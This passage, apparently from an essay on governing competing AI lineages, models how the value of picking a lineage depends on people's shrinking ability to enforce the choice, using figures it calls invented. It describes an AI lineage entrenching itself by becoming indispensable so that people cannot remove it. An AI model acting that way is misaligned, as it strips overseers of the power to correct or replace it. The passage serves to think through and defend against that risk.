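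The model can include this problem by multiplying the judge's gain by the chance that people can enforce the choice. Suppose a judge with an *r* of 0.24 chooses among ten lineages now, with a 90 per cent chance that people can enforce the choice. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.33 spreads. If the judge waits until *r* has risen to 0.6 but the chance of enforcement has fallen to 30 per cent, the expected gain is slightly smaller, at 0.3 × 0.6 × 1.54, or about 0.28 spreads.

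These figures are invented, and they assume that an average lineage ends up in charge when enforcement fails. But the lineage that people cannot remove is likely to be the one best at making itself indispensable. People who want time to improve their judgement would first have to make sure they can enforce it, for instance by not letting any essential service depend on a single lineage.
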